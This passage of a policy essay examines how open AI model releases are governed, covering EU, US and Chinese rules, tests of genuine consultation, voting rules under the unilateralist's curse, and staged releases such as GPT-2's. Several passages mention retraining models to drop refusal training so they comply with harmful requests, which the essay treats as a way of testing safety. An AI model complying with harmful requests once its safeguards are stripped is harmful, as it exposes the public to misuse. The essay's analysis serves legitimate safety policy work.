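| US | Federal testing is voluntary, California requires some disclosure, and export controls can cut off foreign users | Federal testing is voluntary, and California's disclosure rules can apply |
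| China | Many public services need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities | The service rules don't cover publication alone, but the draft export controls would |

The EU has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw a hosted model can end access to it in the EU, but once the weights are published, an order can only stop further distribution. The Commission's powers would therefore be most useful before publication, but a provider doesn't need its approval to release a model.

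The Act exempts open-source models from only some of its requirements. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for officials and for companies that build on the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

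The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, though the Commission can add models trained with fewer. Even if the weights are open, providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models by simulating attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code helps companies comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

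In the United States, the federal framework of August 2026 is voluntary, so a developer can publish a model without asking CAISI to test it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, and OpenAI published a governance framework in May 2026 partly in response, as CIO Dive reported. Disclosure lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, but it doesn't give them a say in whether a model is released. Zhang notes that government bodies have recognised restrictions on open releases as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them.

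China's Interim Measures of 2023 cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, whether the model is open or closed. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Özcan and colleagues find that the rules focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing for unexpected abilities. The rules largely don't apply to a company that posts weights without offering a service to the Chinese public, but they do apply to one that hosts those weights for the public. The export controls proposed in October would apply to the model itself.

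### From publication norms to release standards

The idea that AI researchers should consult others before publishing is older than the current dispute. In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. The paper cites biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of fields that routinely handle information someone could use to cause harm. Its six recommendations encourage individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals to consider harmful consequences earlier and discuss them openly.

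This suited a field whose main product was papers, but it was less useful for a company that could upload a model without submitting anything to a conference. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) addressed companies directly, describing how they could set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards weren't ready. Many companies later adopted such policies, but they set the thresholds and decided whether a model had crossed them themselves.

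In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose moving part of that job outside the company. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on risk thresholds and documented testing methods for open models. Developers could then use a safety case, a structured argument that supports precise claims about a model with evidence. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. The proposal would at least stop each developer from setting its own risk thresholds. But institutes with different priorities would have to agree on standards, and Özcan and colleagues doubt that all of them would treat this work as equally urgent.

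OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety requirements based on models' capabilities, and backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. These proposals would make outside advisers more competent and their advice harder to ignore. How much they would restrain a developer depends on who can act on a bad evaluation result.

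### A test of genuine consultation

A developer can hold many meetings without giving anyone a real chance to change its mind. Four conditions separate that from genuine consultation:

- It happens before the decision, with enough time to act on the advice.
- The advisers can examine the model with its safeguards removed, or evidence from such a version.
- Their advice reaches someone who can stop the release.
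- If the developer overrules the advice, it gives its reasons in writing.

The developer doesn't have to publish every detail of its reasoning, since some details would help attackers. But the advisers should receive the full explanation, and the public should at least learn that there was a disagreement. Written reasons also let people check later whether the developer's predictions were right.

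| Consultation | Before the decision | Without safeguards | Reached someone who could stop it | Written reasons for overruling advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Yes, but with little time for changes | Yes | Yes, the internal advisory group | Public for three of 11 declined recommendations |
| Inkling | Yes | The company reports doing this itself | Not specified | No overruled advice reported |
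| Bird-flu papers | Before publication, but after the experiments | Yes, reviewers saw the full papers | Yes, the journals' editors | The advisers and the dissenters both explained their views |

OpenAI did fairly well at consulting others before releasing gpt-oss. The reviewers could improve its estimate of the danger, but its main failing was not asking them whether the remaining danger was acceptable, which is partly a question about values.

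Thinking Machines describes retraining Inkling to comply with harmful requests as an experiment it ran itself, so it isn't clear whether any of its four outside testers had the retrained version. This matters less for Inkling than it would for a more capable model.

GLM-5.3 was a stronger model and needed a more thorough consultation. Z.ai consulted its security partners before publishing the weights, but the most useful question to ask them was what an attacker could do after removing the refusal training. A developer should get much credit for consulting outsiders only if it can show that it asked them this question and how it answered any objections.

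Passing the test doesn't make a release safe. The advisers may all be wrong, and a developer can write persuasive reasons for a bad decision. But the test makes it harder to use a consultation as publicity, and it gives a developer whose estimate is too optimistic a fair chance of discovering the error.

### Does consultation favour incumbents?

Supporters of open models may reasonably suspect that consultation would protect large companies from competition. A rich company can pay testers and wait a month, while a university or a small start-up may have neither the money nor the time. Rivals who take part can exaggerate the danger to delay a cheaper competitor. The largest companies also have the closest relationships with the testers and are helping to shape the rules.

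OpenAI's explanation for the gpt-oss review supports this objection. If few organisations outside the major AI companies can retrain a model at that scale, a rule requiring every developer to do so would exclude most developers. OpenAI's support for mandatory rules may be sincere, but such rules would be easier for OpenAI to follow than for its smaller rivals.

How much checking a developer does should depend on what its model adds to those already available. If the model is clearly weaker than those, the developer could publish a short comparison and release it. Only a model that might go beyond them would need outside testing with its safeguards removed. At least some newer companies can probably afford this, since Thinking Machines used four outside testers for Inkling and did its own retraining, but a university might not be able to. Public institutes could run the expensive tests for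 developers that can't afford them, and charge large companies for testing theirs.

Rival developers should supply evidence but not have a veto, and an institute or outside testers should check that evidence. The checkers should have a deadline so that they can't block a release by never finishing. The advisers should include people who would use the open model, because a panel of only closed developers and security officials would hear too little about what people lose when a release is delayed.

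Consultation would still favor incumbents somewhat, since large companies can bear any fixed cost more easily. That is a good reason to skip most of the process for a weak model, but much less of a reason when a small company's model could do as much damage as a large company's.

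## Choosing the rule that turns opinions into a decision

If three of a developer's five competent advisers would release a model and two would not, the outcome depends on the decision rule. Under the loosest rule one yes is enough to release the model, while the strictest requires all five to agree. The same five advisers would release a moderately harmful model 58% of the time under the loosest rule and almost never under the strictest.

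### Three ways to follow the principle of conformity

Under the principle of conformity, people should be less willing to act alone, and the same applies to those who can block something alone. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow it: sharing evidence, adjusting one's own belief, and deferring to the group while still disagreeing.

Sharing evidence is the obvious first step, but it takes time, and the people involved may not know about one another. Sometimes sharing the evidence would also mean releasing the thing in dispute. For example, scientists who are unsure whether to publish a dangerous method can't settle the matter by showing everyone the method. AI developers can usually avoid this problem by reporting a model's test results without releasing its weights.

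In 2019 Connor Leahy tried to reproduce GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI was withholding, and planned to publish the copy. Leahy asked for counterarguments, and many people replied. OpenAI also helped measure the copy. According to *Addendum*, Leahy's note on the results, it was much weaker than the original, scoring 43.8 on a standard text-prediction test where GPT-2 scored 18.7 and lower is better. That made publication look less dangerous, but whether to publish still had to be argued separately. Leahy decided against it, partly because someone could use the copy as a shortcut to a stronger model.

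Actors who can't share their views can still adjust their own beliefs, and this adjustment leads to the stricter thresholds for acting alone. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and all know what the others have concluded. Real people start from different assumptions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree, but it is a reason to take a colleague's disagreement seriously.

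The remaining option is to defer in action, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". An engineer who is sure that a release would be good can keep arguing for it without leaking the weights. The group may defer to a law or an existing institution, or create its own procedure. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the risks together, and the moratorium held until a conference produced guidelines in February 1975. Deferring to national law works less well for anything that crosses borders, because whichever country views it most favourably will probably allow it.

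A developer can also defer to an imaginary vote, releasing a model only if most of those able to release it would probably approve. This is less reliable than asking them, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. But it still restrains developers who know they are more optimistic than most, and it is available when competition law makes a real vote with rivals too risky.

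### Five judges and one release

The rules are easiest to compare in the statistical model in which the unilateralist's curse arises. Five judges each estimate the value of a release, V, with independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each judge votes yes if their estimate is above zero.

| Rule | Bad release (V = −1) goes ahead | Good release (V = +1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one yes is enough | 58% | 0.01% |
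| Any one yes is enough, but each judge waits for an estimate of about 1.1 | 8% | 5% |
| One appointed judge decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
| Average of the five estimates | 1% | 1% |

Requiring everyone's agreement makes a harmful release almost impossible, but it also blocks most releases that would do as much good as the harmful one would do harm. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) works out the same trade-off for two managers who each approve a project with probability p. The organisation accepts the project with probability p(2 − p) if one approval is enough, and p² if both managers must approve. For the judges above, p is 0.16 for the bad release and 0.84 for the good one. An organisation that needs only one approval would therefore accept 29% of bad projects and 97% of good ones,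 while one that needs both would accept 3% and 71%.

Appointing one judge removes the group's bias towards acting. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary choice of judge, such as the tallest person, would do this. But a judge who decides alone ignores what the other four know. If the judge first collects everyone's estimates and goes by the average, the error rate falls from 16% to 1%. An institution with sole authority to decide is therefore much better if it has to gather evidence from people who disagree with it.

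The average does slightly better than a majority vote here because it reflects how strongly each judge feels. I would still usually be wary of it in practice, because one judge can change it a lot. If four judges put the value at −1 and a fifth, who wants the release for commercial reasons, claims +6, the average is +0.4 and the group releases the model. A majority vote would reject the release four to one. A sensible compromise is for the judges to pool their evidence and then vote.

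### When judges make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the judges' errors are independent. If all five make the same error, they vote the same way, so any rule in which they vote on their own estimates lets the bad release through 16% of the time, as a single judge would.

Real advisers fall somewhere in between. Suppose half the variation in each judge's error comes from something they all share, such as a flawed test. The average of five estimates then approves the bad release about 10% of the time instead of 1%. Adding a thousand more judges of the same kind only lowers this to 8%, no better than two judges with fully independent errors. A developer with four advisers who all rely on the same biology benchmark should therefore choose a fifth who doesn't use it, even if that person is somewhat less expert.

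Armstrong saw this problem in the flu experiments. When critics challenged them, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own. Such reviewers may be very good at finding errors in a method, but they are likely to share the researchers' view of what the work is worth.

A commenter on a forum post about the curse gives a clearer example. If 90% of a population take their opinion on a topic from the same guru, their agreement should count as one opinion, and the other 10% may have more to add if they reached theirs separately. Agreement between forecasters who usually disagree is much stronger evidence. The commenter's advice to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally" is close to the slogan of Bostrom and colleagues, but the commenter gives a better reason for thinking independently, which is that a vote adds little information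 if the voters have already deferred to one another.

### When a bad release costs more than a good one gains

A majority is the natural rule when releasing a harmful model would be as bad as withholding a beneficial one. If the harm from a bad release is nine times the benefit of a good one, the developer should want to be more than 90% sure that the release would be good, because at 90% the expected gain (0.9 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9). More generally, if the harm is k times the benefit, the developer's confidence should be above k/(k + 1).

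To turn this into a number of votes, suppose that a release is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone looks at the evidence, and that each of five independent judges is right 75% of the time. Each yes multiplies the odds that the release is good by three, and each no divides them by three. Three yes votes and two no votes leave odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, which isn't enough. Four yes votes and one no vote leave odds of 27 to 1, or 96%, which is enough. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one such release in four were good, the same four-to-one vote would give exactly 90%.

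When judges are independent and equally able, the strength of their verdict depends on the margin of votes rather than the proportion. A vote of nine to six has the same margin as four to one, so it gives the same 96%, although only 60% of the judges said yes. In practice, the members of a large panel will share some errors, so the panel should require a margin wider than three votes.

The proportion does matter if people vote on how a decision would affect them. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, considered a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere. This is so cheap that one country could do it for everyone, so without a rule, the country that wants the most cooling decides. Weitzman proposed treating too much cooling as three times as bad as too little, and showed that a three-quarters voting rule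 would then produce the best level. The reason is easier to see in a yes-or-no version, where each person who benefits gains one unit and each person who suffers loses three, so the total is positive only if more than three-quarters of people benefit.

Weitzman called the proposal naive because countries have rarely agreed to be bound by an international vote. Its result also depends on everyone having the same ratio of losses. The proposal is harder to apply to AI releases because it lets a quarter of the voters reduce the cooling later, whereas no vote can recall a model's weights once they are released.

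### Why the NSABB's vote was weaker evidence than it looks

In March 2012 the NSABB voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's bird-flu data. If its members had been independent judges, each right 75% of the time, a margin of six would mean odds of 729 to 1 that publication was right. But the board's decision against full publication four months earlier had been unanimous, as Avian Flu Diary's *ScienceInsider* (2012) noted. Under the same assumptions, eighteen votes against would have meant odds of almost 400 million to 1 against publication.

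The votes moved together because the members had much the same information. According to NSABB, they read the same revised manuscripts, heard the same presentations, questioned the authors and deliberated before voting. If the classified briefing was wrong, it could have misled many of them at once. Osterholm charged that the meeting was slanted, which an NIH official denied in 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). That charge matters less here, since even a fair choice of speakers would have left the members with much the same evidence.

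It is also unclear what a yes vote meant. Maher reported that redaction was no longer a real option, yet the majority recommended publishing Fouchier's results "but not as currently written". They wanted the paper to leave out any additional information that would let someone build a highly dangerous virus that spreads through the air.

A vote also combines what people believe with how much risk they will accept. Two members could both have been 80% sure that publication would do more good than harm and still have voted differently, because one required 60% confidence to vote yes and the other required 90%.

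An AI developer can avoid much of this confusion by asking each adviser to write down a probability before the first meeting and another after the discussion, and by asking separately how sure they would need to be. The first probabilities show how far the advisers agreed before they influenced one another, and the later ones show what they learned.

### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues' voting rules give votes only to the actors who are able to go ahead. These actors are fairly easy to identify, and they are the ones who have to hold back if they lose the vote. But they may be unrepresentative. Some organisations can't release a dangerous model because they thought building one was a bad idea, so leaving them out favours those who liked the idea. For example, a developer that chose not to train its model to find security flaws would have no vote on whether to publish a model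 that can find them.

People affected by the decision have a strong moral claim to be included. If two of three companies favour a release and almost everyone else who would live with the consequences opposes it, a two-to-one vote among the companies hardly settles the matter. But outsiders may lack the relevant information. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues describe a few HIV experts who know how to make the virus spread through the air and can't ask the public whether to publish the method without revealing it. They suggest that the experts imagine how people would vote if they knew about the method. Consulting outsiders is easier for AI, because voters can learn what a model does without receiving a copy.

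A group may also have reason to exclude anyone who won't accept the result. Suppose four of five countries agree to follow a majority vote, and the fifth wants to vote but will release the AI regardless of the result. Letting it vote would give it influence over the others without asking it to give anything up, and excluding it might encourage it to join the agreement. The excluded country could still release the AI, though. In the five-judge model, one holdout who acts on any favourable estimate raises the chance of a bad release from 3% to 17%, even if the other four need three votes to act, which is slightly worse than letting the holdout decide for everyone.

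These three groups can have different jobs. Affected people, or institutions that represent them, can best judge how much worse it is to make a harmful release than to miss a good one. Judges with different methods and sources can estimate how likely the harm is. The developers able to publish need to agree to be bound by the result, but they don't need most of the votes. Weitzman adds that people should ideally choose the voting threshold before anyone faces a real decision, when they know less about which side they will be on. For AI, that means choosing it before a particular company has a model to sell.

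### Would deference have stopped useful mavericks?

Many people we now admire acted against the opinion of nearly everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own principle, and in 2013 they found it embarrassing that it seemed to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. In *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) adds Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. Hornbein argues that in most fields unilateral action does far more good than harm, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to specific harms instead of a general rule.

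Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones. They also suggest that centuries of scientific risk-taking may amount to one large bet on innovation that succeeded by luck, in which case its success is weak evidence about the next bet. Neither reply is fully convincing without a count of the failures, which nobody has made.

A better answer is that the principle doesn't apply to most of the famous cases. It is meant for well-meaning people who disagree about something that one of them can impose on everyone, and it matters most when nobody can undo the result. Slaveholders opposed Tubman's goal; they didn't just estimate its value differently. Semmelweis needed other doctors to copy him, and they could have stopped washing their hands if he had been wrong. Hornbein is still right that the principle can't show that a release is harmful.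 A developer has to estimate the harm first, and can use the principle only to decide how much weight to give its own estimate when others disagree.

Daniel Ellsberg is a harder case. In 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among those able to leak would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that a wider electorate, including the public, might have voted for disclosure. This is reasonable, but it gives a would-be leaker a lot of freedom to imagine an electorate that agrees with them.

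Deference is a much stronger argument against an employee leaking an AI model's weights than against an employee revealing that the company has hidden an alarming test result. Leaking the weights makes the decision for other people, whereas revealing the test result gives them information they need to judge the company's decision.

### Could deference protect a cartel or a veto?

The 2013 version of the paper also discusses a danger, omitted from the published version, that the principle of conformity could help harmful groups act together. A criminal cartel is weaker when any of its bosses might walk out, but a boss who sincerely believed that the cartel served the common good might follow the principle and stay.

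A serious objection to letting AI companies vote on one another's releases is that those selling hosted access would gain from keeping a free competitor off the market, and could honestly believe they were protecting the public. Including users of open models and people with no stake in AI sales would make the vote less self-serving. Limiting the vote to models with a specified dangerous capability would also help, because companies would have less room to block ordinary competition.

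In *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, Davis (2020) was suspicious of people who cite the curse to justify censorship. If any one member of a panel can stop an author from publishing, the panel is subject to the curse in reverse. A commenter replied that the panel could simply vote. Voting is also the right remedy for a release board, although the board may reasonably require four votes out of five when the stakes are unequal.

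Davis also suggested that readers' votes on a published post could be an adequate check. Another commenter pointed out that downvoting someone's home address doesn't make it private again. Similarly, public criticism of a model can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

### Is there already too much conformity?

Hornbein's most persuasive point is that people already face strong pressure to conform, because they are loyal to their friends and can lose funding or a promotion if they dissent. If the curse has been offsetting that pressure, removing it could leave society too cautious. Bostrom and colleagues accept this possibility. In 2013 they compared it to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. The boot is better than the moccasin it replaced, but the mismatch makes walking harder.

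People in AI probably face pressure to release at a developer whose reputation rests on open models, and pressure to withhold at a closed company. Deferring more to colleagues would strengthen whichever habit the company already has, so deferring to people outside it is more useful. In the box-choosing experiments by Lewis and colleagues, players in groups of three were already slightly too cautious when the prize was larger, which suggests that overcorrecting is also a risk.

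Armstrong wanted extra caution mainly where no institution would catch a mistake, and thought large technology companies had the most reason for it. Armstrong's reason was that a popular product can spread too far to regulate afterwards, while a smaller company's product is easier to remove through regulation. That distinction doesn't hold for open weights, because a company with 20 employees can publish a model just as permanently as Google can.

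## Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer widens access to a model in steps and decides at each step whether to go further, rather than making one irreversible decision to publish the weights. A panel that splits three to two over publication might still agree unanimously to let a hundred security teams use the model first. Each step is worth the delay only if the developer learns something that could change the decision or defenders use the time to protect themselves.

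### What waiting is worth

Suppose a release would be worth +10 if the model helps more than it harms and −12 if it doesn't, and the developer puts the chance of the good outcome at 60%. Releasing now is worth 1.2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12), so a developer that had to choose today should publish. But suppose a few months of hosted access would show which outcome to expect, and delaying the benefits would subtract 1. The developer would then publish only in the good case, so waiting is worth 5 (0.6 × 10 − 1). Waiting is better only because the developer would cancel the release in the other 40% of cases.

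A rival can remove the benefit of waiting by publishing an equivalent model in the meantime. The public then gets the good or bad result anyway, worth 1.2 on average, and the delay still subtracts 1. If the chance of this is q, waiting is worth 5 − 4.8q, which stays above the 1.2 from releasing immediately until q reaches about 79%. A developer that skips the wait because "someone will publish it anyway" therefore needs to be fairly sure that this will happen within those few months.

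Real trials can give the wrong answer. If the trial is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 2.84, and a 62% chance of a rival's release is enough to make waiting a mistake. If the trial is right less than about 65% of the time, the developer should publish at once even if no rival is close. If the developer would publish whatever the trial found, waiting is worth only 0.2.

The size of the bad outcome matters too. If it were worth −100 instead of −12, immediate release would be worth −34, while waiting for a perfect trial would still be worth 5. But a trial that is right 80% of the time would no longer be accurate enough to justify release, even after a favourable result. So a few months of hosted access without incident could justify publishing a model whose worst case is a lot of spam, but not one that might help start a pandemic.

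### How long defenders need

Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a defender-first window succeeds, meaning that the selected defenders have working protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window ends:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, λ is the yearly rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction in front is the chance that defenders finish first if there is no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

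| Average time defenders need | Average time adversaries need | 3-month window | 6 months | 1 year | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 2.4 months (μ = 5) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 65% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

The top row uses Commey's baseline rates, which are guesses. At those rates, extending the window from six months to a year adds only ten percentage points. For a three-month window, doubling the defenders' speed helps more than doubling the window's length. A developer might therefore do more good by paying people to write and install fixes than by extending the window. In the bottom row, the window achieves little at any length because adversaries usually finish first.

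The formula describes a single typical deployment. It counts a faulty fix as protection and leaves out the possibility that a defender leaks the model, so the real chances of protection are probably lower. Solaiman recounts a leak from 2022. Stability AI offered hosted access to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, before publishing its weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

### GPT-2: four sizes in 264 days

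On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing among the possible misuses. OpenAI published a smaller version with about 8% as many parameters and withheld the full model, its training data and the training code.

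OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted a staged release in May, when it published the second of four sizes. It released the largest in November, 264 days after the announcement.

| 2019 | What OpenAI published | What it could learn before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | What people built with a weak version, and how soon others copied the full one |
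| May | 355 million, with sample outputs from all four sizes | How well outsiders could detect generated text |
| August | 774 million | Whether anyone abused a version nearly as convincing as the largest |
| November | 1.5 billion | Nothing that could still change the decision |

At each step, OpenAI irreversibly released a smaller model. If people had started abusing the August version, OpenAI could have withheld the largest model but could not have recalled the August one.

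OpenAI also gave four universities and research institutes access to the larger models before publishing them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the contract, which required partners to report on their work every four weeks and to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds.

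### What OpenAI learned

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2. Out of 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model. This is the clearest example of a finding from one stage affecting the next. But OpenAI had published the 774-million version in August, and the full model's lead over the 355-million version, published in May, was more than four times as large. A staged release can make each new version look harmless because it is compared with the one released just before it.

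The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. For example, if 1% of a million posts are machine-written, a detector that is right about 95% of both machine-written and genuine posts would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 49,500 genuine posts.

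OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, mostly after the press coverage in February, but almost none of them had the skill or a plan to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that low-skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. They acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, though they knew several governments had experimented with such models.

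In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan, but it didn't say which findings would be bad enough to do so. When it learned that extremists could retrain the model and that detection was unreliable, it published anyway. That may well have been the right decision, but without a stated threshold, outsiders couldn't tell whether it met OpenAI's own standard.

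### The critics

Within weeks of the announcement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists while refusing it to academics, and had published a list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. OpenAI had called its approach an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF replied that nobody could issue a fix for fake news, and that responsible disclosure always ends in publication, whereas OpenAI had given no date for it.

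Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that secrecy suits technologies that destroy things but not those that deceive people. Faked photographs served Stalin well when few people knew that this was possible, but such fakes lost much of their power once everyone knew about Photoshop. Zhang accepted that a short delay might sometimes be sensible, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date. His argument about deception seems right, but it doesn't cover spam, which is a nuisance even to people who recognise it, or a model that can break into computers.

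MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Vanya Cohen, then a recent master's graduate of Brown University, who thought that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because the model was the best tool for detecting its own text. Solaiman and colleagues found evidence against the claim about detection. A detector they built from RoBERTa, a model that doesn't generate text, was more accurate than one built from a GPT-2 of the same size. OpenAI had also published about 250,000 samples from each size of GPT-2 in May, so researchers could get examples of its writing without the weights, but they needed the weights to study what the full model wrote after someone had retrained it.

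### The people who rebuilt it

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two attempts became public, and they ended differently.

Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced on 6 June that a full-sized copy of GPT-2 would come out on 1 July. A friendly hour-long conversation with OpenAI staff didn't change Leahy's mind, but a later talk with Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, did. Shlegeris was concerned less about GPT-2 than about some later model that really would be dangerous. Shlegeris argued that researchers needed to be able to delay a release without a competitor punishing them for it, and that this habit had to be established before it mattered. On 13 June Leahy decided not to publish. The copy had turned out so weak that the decision was largely a gesture of cooperation.

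Aaron Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy of GPT-2 in August. They were master's students with no experience of language modelling, and they adapted code from Grover, a similar model, using about $50,000 of cloud computing that Google provided. On most tests their copy performed about as well as the original. They and their colleagues reasoned in *OpenGPT-2* that if two students could do this, many others could too, so withholding the copy would protect nobody. They had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers about technical details, without success. We can't know whether a conversation like Leahy's would have changed their minds, but it would have taken little effort to try.

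This looks a lot like the unilateralist's curse. Several groups could have published the full model and most held back, but one release was enough to make it public. It also shows how quickly waiting becomes less useful when many people can copy a model. If each of six groups had an independent 25% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one did would be 82%, which is above the 79% limit in the earlier example. OpenAI had little idea of the real chance. Solaiman and colleagues report that before the announcement they were unsure whether other laboratories would build similar models, and that afterwards they mostly couldn't find out how far the copying had got.

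By November other developers had also released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release. So for about the last two months, the delay was more useful as a demonstration than as protection. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, had made a similar point in August, telling MIT Technology Review that staging wasn't particularly useful for a model so easy to copy but might set a helpful precedent.

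Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, was more critical of the decision five years later. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), he wrote that the predicted misuses did arrive, but mostly years later, with much better models, and had so far done less damage than OpenAI had feared. OpenAI had imagined what a malicious organisation as skilled as itself might do, but in practice misuse spread once ordinary people had simple tools such as ChatGPT. Clark also thought OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its warnings, and suspected that withholding the model had provoked people into copying it.

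That suspicion is plausible, since the title of Gokaslan and Cohen's post ends "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". But a copy made out of defiance matters only if the model is dangerous and nobody would otherwise have had it. If OpenAI had published everything in February, fewer people would have made copies because everyone would already have had the original.

### Hosted stages in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic gave the model to a small group of trusted organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their systems before the public had a comparable model. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone as a hosted service, with safeguards that passed some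 requests to a weaker model.

The Glasswing stage could have shown how many of the reported flaws were real, how long organisations took to fix them, and whether any partner let outsiders use its access. It could show little about attackers, because Anthropic had tried to keep them out. At Commey's baseline rates, a two-month window gives defenders about a 32% chance of being ready in time. That estimate is too pessimistic for Glasswing, because Fable 5's launch did not give attackers an unrestricted model. They could not download a comparable one until late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. To show that the window worked, Anthropic and its partners would need to report how many flaws they had repaired by Fable 5's launch and how many by GLM-5.3's release. Commey points out that without such records, nobody can distinguish a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection".

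Releasing Fable 5 to the public could have shown Anthropic how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work and how people tried to get around them, but the US government intervened after only three days.

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to check the nationality of everyone using a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* describes the order as the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, since other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the capability in question. It warned that the same reasoning could stop every leading developer from launching anything new. Three days later about 100 security experts signed a letter saying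 the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the order as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models.

The models were offline for nearly three weeks. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order could have stopped it from distributing more copies but would not have affected the copies people had already downloaded. A hosted stage can therefore be a real trial, because the developer can end it. But a government can also end it, even if the developer thinks the government is mistaken, and the defenders who signed the letter lost their access along with everyone else. Supporters of open weights can fairly cite the June shutdown as a drawback of hosted access, while people who worry more about misuse can cite it as proof that hosted access can be withdrawn quickly.

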